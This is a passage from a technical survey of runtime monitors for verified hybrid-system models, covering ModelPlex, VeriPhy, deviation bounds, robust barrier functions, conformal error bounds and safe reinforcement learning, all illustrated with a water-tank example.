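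The theorem's conclusion holds as long as the model could have produced the same readings, even if the real system works differently. For example, the level may have risen because of rain while the inlet was blocked.

For controller monitors, the model must consist of a controller followed by a differential equation, repeated in a loop. With H for the conditions attached to the differential equation (t ≤ ε and x ≥ 0 for the tank), the monitor is

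    ⟨control⟩(Υ⁺ ∧ H)

Here Υ⁺ compares only the variables that the controller sets. If J holds when the controller begins, and the states before and after its decision pass this monitor, then the model allows the decision, J still holds after it, and the modelled physics can continue in at least one way. The last guarantee is weak because a differential equation may run for zero seconds, and when the tank is empty and the drain is open, it cannot run for longer.

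The controller monitor is valuable mainly in combination with the safety proof. Since J → [α]J, a permitted decision keeps the system safe until the controller's next turn, provided the world follows the model for that long. The monitor can't check this condition in advance. With 9.5 litres in the tank and a permitted inflow of 0.5, a shower of rain during the next second is enough to push the level past the mark, even though both monitors' checks passed at the start of that second.

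A pass also covers only the moments when the monitor takes a reading. Suppose that m is now the rim of the tank, and that the real inflow is 0.6 litres per second although the controller set 0.5. The water reaches the rim after five sixths of a second, and the rest runs over the side. At the end of the second the gauge shows 10.0 litres, as predicted, and the monitor passes. The theorem still holds, because a level of 10.0 satisfies the specification, but the reading doesn't show that the tank has overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that, without a bound on how far the real system can stray between readings, their monitors detect deviations only at the sampled moments and the fallback becomes a best effort.

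The theorem also depends on which variables are monitored. In its basic form, it assumes that every variable the model doesn't change stays constant, even an irrelevant one such as the temperature of the water. Mitsch and Platzer therefore prove a version in which irrelevant variables may change freely. The monitored variables must then include every variable that the program changes and every variable on which the safety formula or the monitor depends. The capacity m is one of these. If the tank tilts so that it overflows at nine litres, a controller that still uses m = 10 may overfill it, and the controller monitor will not detect the error. An engineer can add a check that m has not changed, but only if some instrument measures it. The method provides no check for a safety-relevant quantity that the modeller never thought of.

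The monitor also can't detect a stuck float if its reading happens to agree with the predicted level.

### The older Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998 as a way to upgrade control systems safely while they run, pairs an experimental controller with a highly reliable one. If the experimental controller misses a deadline or violates its specification, the system switches to the reliable one. Engineers can therefore use an unverified experimental controller, because safety depends on the reliable controller and the switching rule.

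ModelPlex keeps this layout, with the monitor between the controller and the valves, brakes or motors. Mitsch and Platzer see two main differences from Simplex. First, Simplex relies on other methods to verify the reliable controller, whereas ModelPlex derives the switching conditions from the verified model and proves them correct in the same logic. Second, Simplex checks the controller but assumes that the physical system behaves as modelled. In the simulated tank, checking only the controller would have missed the disturbance at 12 seconds.

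The second difference is the important one when the model is wrong, but the fallback's safety proof also depends on the model. When the controller monitor raises an alarm, the model may still be accurate, and if it is, the proof applies and switching to the fallback is safe. An alarm from the model monitor means that something has happened that the model doesn't allow, so the fallback's proof may no longer apply. Opening the drain will probably still help, but that is now an engineering judgement.

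### The five case studies

The 2014 method of deriving monitors split the proof into branches, and similar conditions accumulated on each. Mathematica, a commercial algebra program, then simplified the result without producing a proof, so the prover had to verify the finished monitor again. For one controller that has to obey changing speed limits, this second verification took 226,543 proof steps. The 2016 version rewrites the formula in place, inside a newer prover called KeYmaera X, and produces the proof of correctness together with the monitor. This reduced the speed-limit controller's monitor from 2,452 operators to 163.

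Mitsch and Platzer tried the method on the tank and on four models from earlier verification projects. The table gives each model's dimension (the number of variables and function symbols) and the number of steps in its safety proof. Monitor size is the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in the formula. The last column gives the relative time needed to derive each controller monitor using the faster of two 2016 procedures, with the robot's time set to 100.

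| Model | Dimension | Safety proof steps | Controller monitor size | Model monitor size | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 5 | 38 | 12 | 58 | 1 |
| Cruise control | 11 | 969 | 78 | 1,111 (2014 method) | 14 |
| Speed limit | 9 | 410 | 163 | 19,850 (2014 method) | 9 |
| European train control | 16 | 193 | 153 (2014 method) | none reported | none reported |
| Ground robot | 14 | 3,350 | 108 | none reported | 100 |

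The controller monitors are small enough to run on almost any processor. Even the formula with 19,850 operators should not be a serious burden, because the time needed to evaluate a formula for given numbers grows only in proportion to its length. Proving such a formula for all numbers is much harder, so ModelPlex does that in advance. A person could not realistically check the longest monitor by reading it, so confidence in it depends entirely on the prover.

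The evidence is thinner for model monitors, which compare the model with the world. The fully automatic 2016 method produced one only for the tank. At the time, KeYmaera X could not handle many kinds of differential equation inside a diamond formula. The robot's equations, for instance, have no solution of the simple kind that made the tank's derivation work. Mitsch and Platzer do prove that a computer can always derive the monitors when the equations are solvable and the model has no loops inside its main loop. The evaluation derives the formulas for the cars, the train and the robot but runs only the tank's monitors, and only in simulation.

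### From a formula to machine code

A monitor formula uses real numbers, but a processor rounds them, and a rounding error in (m − x)/ε could let through a flow slightly above the limit. A mistake in the program that reads the sensors, evaluates the formula and operates the brakes would also void the proof's guarantee. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) automatically turns a verified dL model into machine code, with a proof for each stage.

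Their example is a robot driving down a corridor. It can set its speed v immediately to anything between 0 and V, and it must not hit an obstacle at distance d. The model lets it drive only if d ≥ εV, because the obstacle is then out of reach until the controller's next turn. Otherwise it must stop. The core of the controller monitor is

    (d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V)  ∨  v⁺ = 0

The two sides of "or" correspond to the two programs, drive and stop, that the modelled controller can choose between.

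The pipeline places the monitors in a loop that Bohrer and colleagues call a sandbox. The sandbox first checks the starting conditions. On each pass, it gets a decision from an untrusted controller, which can be any program in any language. If the decision fails the controller monitor, the sandbox uses the verified fallback instead, which is to stop. It then carries out the resulting action, reads the sensors again and compares the readings with the physical part of the model.

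For the comparison with physics, Bohrer and colleagues avoid the false alarms that the tank's monitor would raise. An exact check would require d⁺ = d − v·t⁺, and no real sensor would agree with that to the last digit. But the safety proof never uses the exact position. It needs only the inequality

    d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

which means that the robot still has enough room for the rest of the control interval. The sandbox checks this inequality and the time limit instead. A robot that moves more slowly than expected therefore passes. The same idea works for the tank. With a positive inflow, the corresponding condition is x⁺ ≤ m − f(ε − t⁺), and after the full second this becomes x⁺ ≤ 10. A reading of 9.9 litres now passes and 10.1 still fails. The price is that the monitor no longer notices a model that is wrong in a harmless direction. A slow leak would go unreported, although it might be the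 first sign of a serious fault.

To deal with rounding, VeriPhy represents each quantity by two 32-bit whole numbers, one at or below the true value and one at or above it. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. If x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 2 and 3, x < y is unknown, because both might equal 2. The sandbox treats an unknown result from the controller monitor as a failure and uses the fallback. Bohrer and colleagues prove that whenever the interval calculation gives "true", the formula is true for the exact real values.

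The last stage translates the sandbox into CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked proof of correctness, as the C compiler CompCert does. The result runs on common ARM and Intel-type processors, and Bohrer and colleagues tested it on an ordinary commercial robot. To reduce the need to trust KeYmaera X, they also recheck its proofs with a separate program verified in another prover, Isabelle/HOL. The sandbox proofs are about 200,000 steps long, and the compiled checker verifies the corridor robot's proof in 6.5 seconds.

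The many remaining premises are explicit. Bohrer and colleagues list the components that must be trusted, which are the cores of two theorem provers, a hand-written parser, the software that decides arithmetic questions, and a partly manual translation between provers. The untrusted controller must also be unable to overwrite the sandbox's memory. The CakeML program reaches the sensors and motors through six external functions, which the user writes in C without a proof. A specification of about 150 lines states what these functions must do, for example that the sensing function returns the true values. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems were in this kind of connecting code. VeriPhy still needs such code, but keeps it small and states precisely what it must do.

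The main theorem for the sandbox is φ → [sandbox]ψ. The sandbox models the comparison with physics as a test that discards every run that fails it, so the theorem proves nothing about a robot whose surroundings have stopped following the model. In the compiled program, a failed test ends the control loop, reports a violation and runs whatever recovery code the user has supplied. Bohrer and colleagues say that this code is unverified and that no fallback can guarantee safety once all the physical assumptions have failed.

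## Safety when the model's error is bounded

Detecting an error does not by itself prevent harm. In ordinary software, a monitor can often suspend the program and let other code handle the error before it does harm. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, explain that this fails for physical systems because a controller cannot go back and try a different action. To keep a tank from overflowing, the controller has to act before the water reaches the rim, and therefore before anyone has seen how the water will behave. A guarantee is still possible if there is a known limit on how far that behaviour can differ from the model.

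### Predicting the worst case until the next check

The prediction monitor in ModelPlex uses a second model of the physics alongside the verified one. This second model is looser, and in its simplest form it allows the real rate of change to differ from the modelled rate by up to δ, the deviation bound. For the tank, it is

    deviating water:  t := 0; {t′ = 1, f − δ ≤ x′ ≤ f + δ & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0}

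The monitor adds one condition to the controller monitor:

    ⟨control⟩(Υ⁺ ∧ H ∧ [deviating water]J)

As before, Υ⁺ compares the variables that the controller sets with their recorded values, H stands for the conditions attached to the differential equation, and J is the invariant. The diamond is enough for the controller because it has already made its decision, and the model only has to allow that decision. The water needs a box because nobody knows yet which of its possible behaviours will occur, so all of them must preserve J.

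Mitsch and Platzer prove that if J holds when the controller begins and its decision passes the prediction monitor, J holds until the next check, as long as the physics deviates from the model by no more than δ. The prediction monitor therefore rules out in advance an overflow between readings, which a model monitor could miss.

For the tank, the condition reduces to simple arithmetic. If f + δ is positive, the highest possible level comes at the end of the interval and equals x + (f + δ)ε. The controller must therefore choose

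    f ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ

The tank from the previous section contains 9.5 litres, its mark is at m = 10, and checks are one second apart. The verified model allows an inflow of up to 0.5 litres per second. With a deviation bound of 0.2, the largest permitted inflow falls to 0.3. If rain then adds the full 0.2 litres per second, the level ends exactly at the mark.

Writing an unknown inflow of up to D into the verified model gives the same limit, but the safety proof then has to cover that disturbance over any number of passes through the loop. The prediction monitor considers only one pass at a time, so engineers can keep a simple model for the proof and put the expected errors in a separate one. The monitor also doesn't interfere with the controller when the tank has plenty of room. With five litres in the tank, the limit is 4.8 litres per second, far more than the inlet pipe can deliver.

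Mitsch and Platzer show that a computer can always derive a prediction monitor if the modelled equations have a simple solution, the program has no inner loops and δ is a constant added to the rate. The proof surrounds the undisturbed solution with a band that widens at the rate δ. The only prediction monitor in their 2016 evaluation is the tank's, a formula with 43 operators that took 135 proof steps to derive, 31 of them by hand.

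### Why there must be a bound

If the deviation has no limit, the controller cannot guarantee safety with any flow f, even by opening the drain completely. An extra inflow greater than (m − x)/ε − f will push the level past the mark before the next check. Mitsch and Platzer conclude that unbounded deviation between readings is unsafe "no matter how hard a controller tries".

Checking more often does not rule out an overflow when the model's error is unbounded, because a shorter interval only raises the rate of inflow needed to cause one, and any rate is possible. Once the error is bounded, frequent checks are useful because the level can depart from the prediction by at most δ·ε litres between checks. That is 0.2 litres if the controller runs once a second and 0.02 litres if it runs ten times a second.

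A bound that is too small gives a false guarantee. If the monitor uses a bound of 0.2 litres per second but the extra inflow is really 0.6, it approves a flow of 0.3. The level then rises by 0.9 litres in the next second, to 10.4. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the extra inflow stays within the bound.

An engineer can compare each new reading with the bound, and a reading of 10.4 would show that 0.2 was wrong. But a reading within the bound can't confirm it, because the engineer learns only the average deviation since the last reading. With the inflow set to 0.3, a cloudburst could add half a litre in the first half second and a leak could remove it in the next. The next reading would be 9.8 litres, as predicted, although the level had reached 10.15 in between.

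The bound must also suit the kind of error that can occur. A limit on how fast the water level changes does not cover a sudden jump, such as when somebody tips a bucket of water into the tank. If the bucket's size is known, leaving room for that many litres covers it. Bounding the error is harder for software agents, because their surroundings change mostly in jumps. A payment either goes through or it does not, and there may be no natural scale on which the actual result could be within 0.2 of the predicted one.

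### The fallback has a premise too

When a monitor rejects the controller's choice, the tank's fallback opens the drain, which lowers the level by one litre per second. Starting from 9.5 litres, the fallback keeps the level at or below 10 for the next second only if the extra inflow is at most 1.5 litres per second. At 1.5, the tank is full after that second and gains another half litre in the next. In the long run, the fallback can keep the level within the limit only if the extra inflow is at most one litre per second, which is all the drain can remove.

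Mitsch and Platzer (2018) define a fallback as any program whose decisions always pass the controller monitor, and they prove two theorems about what a fallback can achieve.

One theorem shows that the system can recover from a bad command. If J holds and the monitor rejects the flow that the controller requests, replacing the request with the fallback's choice ensures that J holds in every state that the modelled physics can then reach. Recovery is possible because the system discards the rejected command before it affects the water.

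The other theorem covers cases where the world departs from the model. In three successive readings, the change from the first to the second may fit the model while the change from the second to the third does not. The theorem then guarantees that J would have been preserved if the fallback had taken over at the second reading, where the violation began. But the monitor can't detect the violation until the third. For the guarantee to apply in the tank, the fallback would have to open the drain one second before the reading that triggers it.

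The theorem also assumes that the water follows the exact model again once the fallback has taken over. This may be reasonable after a brief disturbance, but not after a burst pipe. The theorem by itself therefore offers little protection for a real tank.

The prediction monitor supplies much of what is missing. If it passed at the previous check and the deviation stayed within the bound, J is still true when the model monitor raises its alarm. The fallback therefore starts from a safe state. To keep the system safe from there, it needs a proof that also allows for deviations:

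    J → [fallback; deviating water]J

Opening the drain satisfies this formula for any δ up to one litre per second. The 2018 definition does not require a proof of the formula, because the controller monitor covers only the exact model. A fallback that only shuts the inlet of a full tank would pass, since the modelled level then stays at 10, but any rain would make a real tank overflow.

### Errors in valves, clocks and gauges

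Much of the difference between a model and reality comes from the system's own instruments. Manufacturers often specify the accuracy of a valve, clock or gauge, which makes these errors easier to bound than the weather. Mitsch and Platzer give a version of the tank that includes all three. The gauge reading, written x̂ here, is within u litres of the true level. The actual inflow is at most d times the chosen one, and the clock that wakes the controller may run slow by a fraction c. The largest safe inflow becomes

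    f ≤ (m − x̂ − u)·(1 − c)/(d·ε)

At a reading of 9.5 litres, the limit falls from 0.5 to about 0.35 litres per second if the gauge can be off by up to 0.1 litres, the flow can be up to 10 per cent above the setting and the clock can be up to 5 per cent slow. The model bounds flow and clock errors only in the dangerous direction, so the limit remains safe however much the tank leaks or the clock runs fast.

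Such a formula determines how careful the controller must be. The model monitor, however, must check whether the world still follows the model, without access to the true values. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) solve this by testing whether any true values within the permitted error would explain the readings.

For an imprecise actuator, the model first lets the controller choose a command u. The physics then uses a value ũ that may differ from u by up to Δ. No instrument measures ũ directly, so the monitor is

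    ⟨α⟩ ∃ũ⁺ Υ⁺

which means that some actual effect within the permitted range would explain everything that the instruments did record. For the tank, with f⁺ as the chosen flow, the formula requires the new level to lie within Δ·t⁺ of x + f⁺·t⁺. If Δ is 0.1 and the controller chooses 0.4, any level from 9.8 to 10.0 litres passes after one second. The exact monitor would have accepted only 9.9. A passed check still guarantees that J holds, provided that the safety proof covers the disturbance and J does not depend on the unseen ũ.

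Sensor errors are more dangerous, because an explanation can be possible without being true. Suppose that the readings fit both a safe level and an unsafe one. The monitor only has to find one explanation, so it would pass. Mitsch and Platzer therefore divide the work between the monitor and an advance proof. With y for the true value and ŷ for the reading, the monitor looks for at least one true value that could have led to the new reading:

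    ∃y within Δ of ŷ:  ⟨α⟩ ∃y⁺ Υ⁺

The advance proof covers every true value compatible with the readings, so it has to show that if J holds for all values within Δ of the present reading, J will also hold for all values within Δ of the next one. A controller with this property is called contraction-safe. If the controller is contraction-safe and the monitor passes, J holds for the true value.

This property can greatly reduce the inflow a controller can allow. Assume again that the gauge may be wrong by 0.1 litres, but that the valve and clock are perfect. At a reading of 9.5 litres, the true level may be 9.6. After the next second, the gauge may read 0.1 litres above the true level, and the range around that reading extends another 0.1 litres upwards. The inflow can be at most 0.2 litres per second if the whole range is to stay below the mark. A controller that protects only the true level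 could allow 0.4.

All these results assume that no sensor is wrong by more than Δ. Mitsch and Platzer leave it to sensor fusion, which combines several sensors, to find faulty instruments and correct outliers. The monitors can't always do this themselves. A gauge that always reads 0.3 litres too low would pass every check on the tank, because the changes between its readings are correct.

### Slow drift

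Comparing only two readings at a time has a further weakness. In Mitsch and Platzer's example, an aircraft must avoid an intruder, another aircraft whose speed the model assumes to be constant. A sensor measures the intruder's speed with an error of up to Δ = 0.1, in the model's units. If one reading is too low and the next too high, they can differ by as much as 0.2 even though the speed hasn't changed, so the monitor has to accept any change of up to 0.2.

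But it accepts another change of 0.2 at the next step, and another after that, because it does not remember the earlier readings. Over n steps the readings can move by 2Δn, and the true value may be a further Δ away at each end. The total possible drift is

    2Δ(n + 1)

After nine steps this comes to 2.0, although the intruder's speed in the example is only 0.5. A pairwise monitor would detect a sudden jump of 0.3 at once but could accept a gradual fourfold increase in speed.

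The remedy is to carry forward the range of true values that fit all the readings so far. Mitsch and Platzer call this a rolling state estimator. For a constant speed, each new reading allows true speeds within 0.1 of it, and the estimator keeps only those that the earlier readings also allowed. The following readings rise by 0.08 each time:

| Reading | Pairwise check | Speeds that fit all readings so far |
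|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | no earlier reading | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.58 | passes | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| 0.66 | passes | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| 0.74 | passes | none |

At the fourth reading no constant speed fits, so the estimator raises an alarm. It stores only the two ends of the range, so it needs very little memory. For quantities that change, such as a water level, it first shifts the range by the model's predicted change. The range never becomes wider, and random sensor errors usually make it narrower. With a narrower range, the controller has fewer possible true values to guard against.

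The method assumes that the model predicts each step exactly, apart from the errors the model includes. If the intruder's pilot can change speed, old readings are a less reliable guide to the present speed, and a range computed as if the speed were constant will cause false alarms.

### What these monitors cost

Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for five systems: the tank, the two aircraft, a train, road traffic and a ground robot. Each had an original version, a version with actuator disturbance and a version with sensor error. The aircraft and the robot move along curves whose equations have no simple solution, which had been an obstacle to deriving model monitors. The 2018 method checks only that the new position satisfies conditions that the safety proof showed to hold throughout the motion, so it doesn't have to compute the curve. An aircraft that flies a slightly different curve can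 therefore pass the check if it stays within the region that the proof requires.

With sensor error included, the tank's monitor has 100 operators and took a few seconds to derive. The robot's monitor has 10,980 operators because the software could not simplify it within a two-minute limit. The whole derivation took about half an hour. An engineer has to derive a monitor only once per model.

They also simulated the tank, the aircraft and the train, in most cases with 100 runs of 50 control cycles. When the sensors were perfect, the monitors classified every step correctly, even with actuator disturbance. When the tank's gauge had random errors, about 6 per cent of the steps that passed contained a missed deviation, and about 7 per cent of the harmless steps caused an alarm. Missed deviations don't contradict the theorems, because a pass guarantees only that the invariant holds, and a deviation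 too small to distinguish from gauge error can leave the tank safe. The simulated errors stayed within the assumed limits, so the tests don't measure how often real instruments exceed them.

### Bounds from physics

Someone still has to choose the numbers δ and Δ, and can sometimes get them from known physical limits. Ghosh and André (2024), in *Offline and Online Energy-Efficient Monitoring of Scattered Uncertain Logs*, note that people who monitor a car generally know its maximum speed or acceleration, even if they know nothing about its software. Ghosh and André put such limits into a bounding model, which is meant to contain everything the real system can do.

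A bounding model can show when a sensor reading is unnecessary. Suppose the tank holds 9.5 litres, the inlet is closed, and rain and leaks can add at most 0.2 litres per second. The water can't reach the 10-litre mark for at least 2.5 seconds, so a monitor that only watches the tank can switch off its gauge until then. Ghosh and André use this idea to save energy and network traffic. They prove that it misses no violation at the discrete time steps they consider, though violations between those steps remain possible.

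Their method assumes that the system complies with its model, whereas ModelPlex checks whether it does. They tested the method on models of an anaesthesia pump, a car's cruise control and an orbiting aircraft, but generated the test data by simulating the bounding models. The tests could therefore show how many readings the method saves, but not whether a real patient or car would stay within the bounds.

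### Robust barrier functions

Control engineers have another way of building a deviation bound into a controller, and most recent work on estimating such bounds uses it. A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state. The number is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The controller may let h shrink, but no faster than in proportion to its current value:

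    h′ ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive constant. As h gets smaller, it must shrink more slowly, so a system that starts in the safe region never leaves it. Software can apply this rule to an untrusted controller by choosing, at each moment, the permitted action closest to the controller's output.

The difficulty is that h′ depends on the real physics, while the software knows only a model f̂. A robust barrier function adds a margin r for the model's error:

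    ∇h(x)·f̂(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖·r

The first term is the rate at which h changes according to the model when the controller takes action u. The length of the gradient, ‖∇h(x)‖, measures how sensitive h is to changes in the state. An error of size r can lower the rate by at most ‖∇h(x)‖·r, so if the model's error never exceeds r, the original rule holds for the real system.

For the tank, h can be the remaining room, m − x. With γ equal to 1 per second, the condition becomes f ≤ (m − x) − r. At 9.5 litres with r = 0.2, the largest permitted flow is again 0.3. The two methods agree here because 1/γ equals the one-second interval between checks. In general they differ, because the barrier condition assumes the controller adjusts its action continuously, whereas the prediction monitor allows for the time between its checks.

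Errors in the state estimate also require a safety margin. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) strengthens the barrier condition according to a known bound on the estimation error, without requiring a new function h. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) lets the bound vary from state to state and adjusts the strength of the condition during operation. Both methods need the error bound as an input.

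### Estimating the bound from data

Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound r with a stated probability of holding. The largest error recorded while running the system does not by itself guarantee a bound, because a larger error may occur later.

The method takes the largest model error from each of N calibration runs of the real system, all of the same length. For a failure probability p, it sorts these N errors from smallest to largest and selects the one at position (1 − p)(N + 1), rounded up. The largest error in a new run will not exceed this value with probability at least 1 − p. This holds if the new run is generated in the same way as the calibration runs, because its error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The method requires no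 knowledge of the true physics or the distribution of the errors.

The number of runs limits how small p can be. A failure probability of 5 per cent requires at least 19 runs, and one in a thousand requires at least 999. With only 19 runs, the 5 per cent bound is the largest error observed. The stated probability is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn. Hsu and Tsukamoto's formula for a fixed set implies that a bound from 19 runs has about a 14 per cent chance of covering fewer than 90 per cent of future runs.

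They prove that, with r set to this bound, the system stays in the safe region throughout a run with probability at least 1 − p. They tested the method in simulations of four standard control problems. The main premise is exchangeability, meaning that the calibration runs and the new run could be reordered without changing any probabilities. A change in the weather, wear in a valve or a new operator could make this premise false.

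The controller itself can also make the error bound r false. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues raise this objection in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026). The bound comes from runs with an old controller. Engineers then use it to design a new controller, which takes the system to different states and issues different commands. The model may be much less accurate for those states and commands. To get a valid bound, the engineers would need runs with the new controller, but they can't build that controller without the bound.

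Their example shows how badly this can fail. An object at position x moves along a line and must not go below 0. According to the model, a command u moves it at speed u. In reality, it moves in the opposite direction, at speed −(1 + x)u. During calibration, the object starts at a random position between 0 and 1 and receives a small negative command, say −0.1, for one second. It always moves upwards, so every run is safe. For a failure probability of 10 per cent, the resulting bound on the model's error is about 0.31.

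Now a new controller enforces the robust barrier condition. At position 0 the condition requires a command of at least 0.31, because the model predicts that this will push the object upwards fast enough to outweigh any error within the supposed bound. The real object moves down at a speed of at least 0.31 and leaves the safe region. The model's error at that point is at least 0.62, twice the supposed bound. More data from the old controller would not have helped, since the large errors appear only when the new controller acts.

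Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose changing the controller in small steps, collecting new runs and calculating a new bound after each change. They limit how much the model's error may grow from one controller to the next, derive from that limit how far the controller may change, and use a form of conformal prediction that tolerates a shift of that size. They prove that the probabilistic guarantee carries over from step to step, and they demonstrate the method on three case studies. This seems a sound answer to the circularity, but it requires repeated runs on the real system and handles only shifts that the controller causes. If the surroundings change for some other reason, the premise can still fail.

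The same statistical method can estimate sensor error. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) records, for each calibration run, the largest difference between the true state and the controller's estimate of it at the sampling times. This requires offline data that includes measurements of the full state. A laboratory may be able to get these by tracking a robot precisely with cameras, but for many other systems, nobody can measure the states that the controller can't.

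### Controllers that don't need to know the bound

Some recent designs don't need to know the value of the bound. *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the barrier condition that resists the system's motion toward the edge of the safe region. *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Xiao and Zhang, 2025) offers two variants, one that uses information about the disturbance and one that needs none. Their guarantees cover both abrupt and smooth disturbances.

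For the tank, a simple version of the idea would require the outflow to grow without limit as the remaining room shrinks to zero. However large the extra inflow is, the required outflow then exceeds it at some level below the mark, and the designer doesn't need to know which level.

Both papers still prove safety only for bounded disturbances, so a limit must exist even if nobody knows it. The tank's drain can remove only one litre per second, so it cannot deliver an outflow that grows without limit. If the extra inflow may exceed one litre per second, no rule for opening the drain can guarantee that a full tank won't overflow. To know that the real system is safe, someone needs a number for the worst disturbance to compare with what the equipment can handle.

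A worst-case bound can also be much larger than necessary. If part of the error comes from a fixed but unknown parameter, data collected during operation can reduce the bound. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) starts with a guarantee for the worst parameter and relaxes it as the system learns. For example, if the tank's extra inflow is constant, a few accurate readings might show that it is at most 0.05 litres per second instead of 0.2. At 9.5 litres, the controller could then raise its limit from 0.3 to 0.45. However, the level could pass the mark if the inflow is not actually constant.

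## Acting safely under several candidate models

A deviation bound suits errors of degree, such as a pump that runs slightly fast. A model can also be wrong about which of several distinct conditions holds, such as whether a road is dry or icy, or whether an approaching aircraft has its own collision avoidance system. Engineers can often list these possibilities without knowing which one the machine will encounter. They can then prove a controller safe for each candidate model and have the machine test, while it runs, which candidates fit.

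Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and learns which actions bring the most reward. Trial and error is dangerous in a car, so the first problem is to keep the software safe while it learns.

### Learning inside one verified model

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), solve this problem for a single model with a method they call justified speculative control, in which a learner chooses among the actions a verified controller allows. The tank's controller, for example, allows any flow up to a limit. The safety proof doesn't show which flow is best, so the learner chooses one.

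Before each action, the software uses the model monitor to check whether the last observed change fits the model. If it does, the learner may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor; otherwise, the learner may choose any action.

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, every state the learner reaches is safe. Accurate here means that whenever the modelled controller allows an action, the modelled physics allows what the real environment does next. The theorem holds for any learning algorithm and covers training as well as the finished controller.

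The choice of action is unrestricted after a failed check because the model that ruled out the other actions has turned out to be wrong, so it no longer justifies forbidding them. But the model's failure doesn't make those actions safe, and ModelPlex would use a fallback at this point. In a companion paper, *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), Fulton and Platzer call the unrestricted mode a best-effort attempt and note that no safety guarantee remains unless the deviations are bounded.

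The guarantee may not hold even once the world matches the model again, because a disturbance may have broken the invariant. If a disturbance has pushed a car too close to the one in front, the car can satisfy the controller monitor from then on and still crash.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to follow the car ahead. With an accurate model and 100,000 training steps, the restricted learner did not crash from any of 12,848 starting states, while an ordinary learner crashed from 10,492. The ordinary learner is a weak baseline, though, because it had hardly improved since its first 1,000 steps. The restricted learner also followed poorly, losing the leading car from 12,375 of the starting states and following it steadily from only 473.

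In a second test, the simulator shifted the car's relative position by two units in 5 per cent of the steps, which the model did not allow for. The restricted learner crashed from 5 starting states and the ordinary one from 10,561. A variant that rewarded the learner for returning to modelled behaviour did slightly better as the disturbances became more frequent, crashing from 34 states instead of 41 when they occurred in half the steps. The results are encouraging for small disturbances in a simple simulation, but no theorem supports them.

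### Changing the model and its proof together

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) start with several models so that the safety guarantee can survive the failure of one. Each model needs its own safety proof, and writing many proofs by hand would take too long, so they generate new models from old ones using "verification-preserving model updates". Each update takes a model and its safety proof and produces a changed model with its own safety proof.

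A model's equations are assumptions about the world, and the controller's limits follow from those equations and the specification. An update that changes the equations therefore usually has to change the limits and repair the proof too. For example, when the tank's equation gained an unknown inflow of up to D, the controller's limit had to fall by D. An update makes all these changes automatically, which is possible because KeYmaera X stores proofs as scripts that another program can edit.

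The simplest update replaces an unknown constant with a number. Fulton and Platzer's example is a car with maximum braking B and a three-step proof script. The script assumes the starting conditions, uses the invariant that the distance to the obstacle exceeds v²/2B, and leaves the remaining arithmetic to the prover. Once engineers measure B, the update substitutes the number for B in both the model and the script.

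Other updates in their library make larger changes. One adds a disturbance to the equations. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and requires the controller to avoid the whole circle. A third replaces worst-case bounds with closer approximations. The most ambitious update needs no initial model. It searches exhaustively for linear differential equations that fit recorded data, then derives a controller and a safety proof from them. The proof guarantees safety only if the equations are accurate, and equations that fit past data may still fail later.

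Engineers can apply every update to every model, then apply them all again to the results. With five updates that each produce one new model, three rounds turn a single model into as many as 156. The true environment then need not be among the original models, as long as some sequence of updates produces it.

### Acting safely under every remaining candidate

Fulton and Platzer call their algorithm model update learning. Each candidate comes with a safety proof, a controller monitor and a model monitor. With M for the set of remaining candidates, each round works as follows:

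    1. Remove from M every candidate whose model monitor rejects the last change.
    2. Find the actions that pass the controller monitors of all candidates in M.
    3. Let the learner choose one of these actions, and observe the result.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it at either 5 or 8 m/s², depending on the road. Ignoring reaction time, its stopping distance is v²/2b, where v is its speed and b is its deceleration. This gives 40 metres under the first candidate model and 25 metres under the second. While both models remain possible, the car must start braking at least 40 metres from the obstacle to be sure of stopping in time.

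If the road is good, the car slows to 12 m/s after one second of braking. The first candidate predicted 15 m/s, so the algorithm discards it. The car is now 24 metres from the obstacle and needs only 9 metres to stop, so it can ease off the brakes.

The safety theorem guarantees that every state the system reaches is safe if one of the initial candidates is accurate and has a valid safety proof. The accurate candidate allows everything that really happens, so observations never refute it and it stays in M. Every action the learner takes must therefore pass this candidate's controller monitor, and the candidate's safety proof covers the result. The other candidates can be wrong in any way without making the system unsafe, though they can make it too cautious.

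The main premise is realizability, which means that the true environment is among the candidate models. A candidate that over-approximates the true environment also satisfies this premise, so no candidate has to match it exactly.

Fulton and Platzer also require every state to have at least one action that is safe under all the remaining candidates. This requirement can fail even when each candidate has a safe action of its own. Suppose rain is falling into a full tank, and two candidates disagree about which position of a switch opens the drain. Each position opens the drain under one candidate and lets the tank overflow under the other, so neither is safe under both.

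The proof also assumes that the accurate candidate's model monitor accepts every real change, but some ModelPlex monitors can raise false alarms. With a single model, a false alarm only triggers the fallback unnecessarily. Here it would permanently remove the accurate candidate, because the algorithm never restores candidates. An inaccurate speedometer could also cause this removal.

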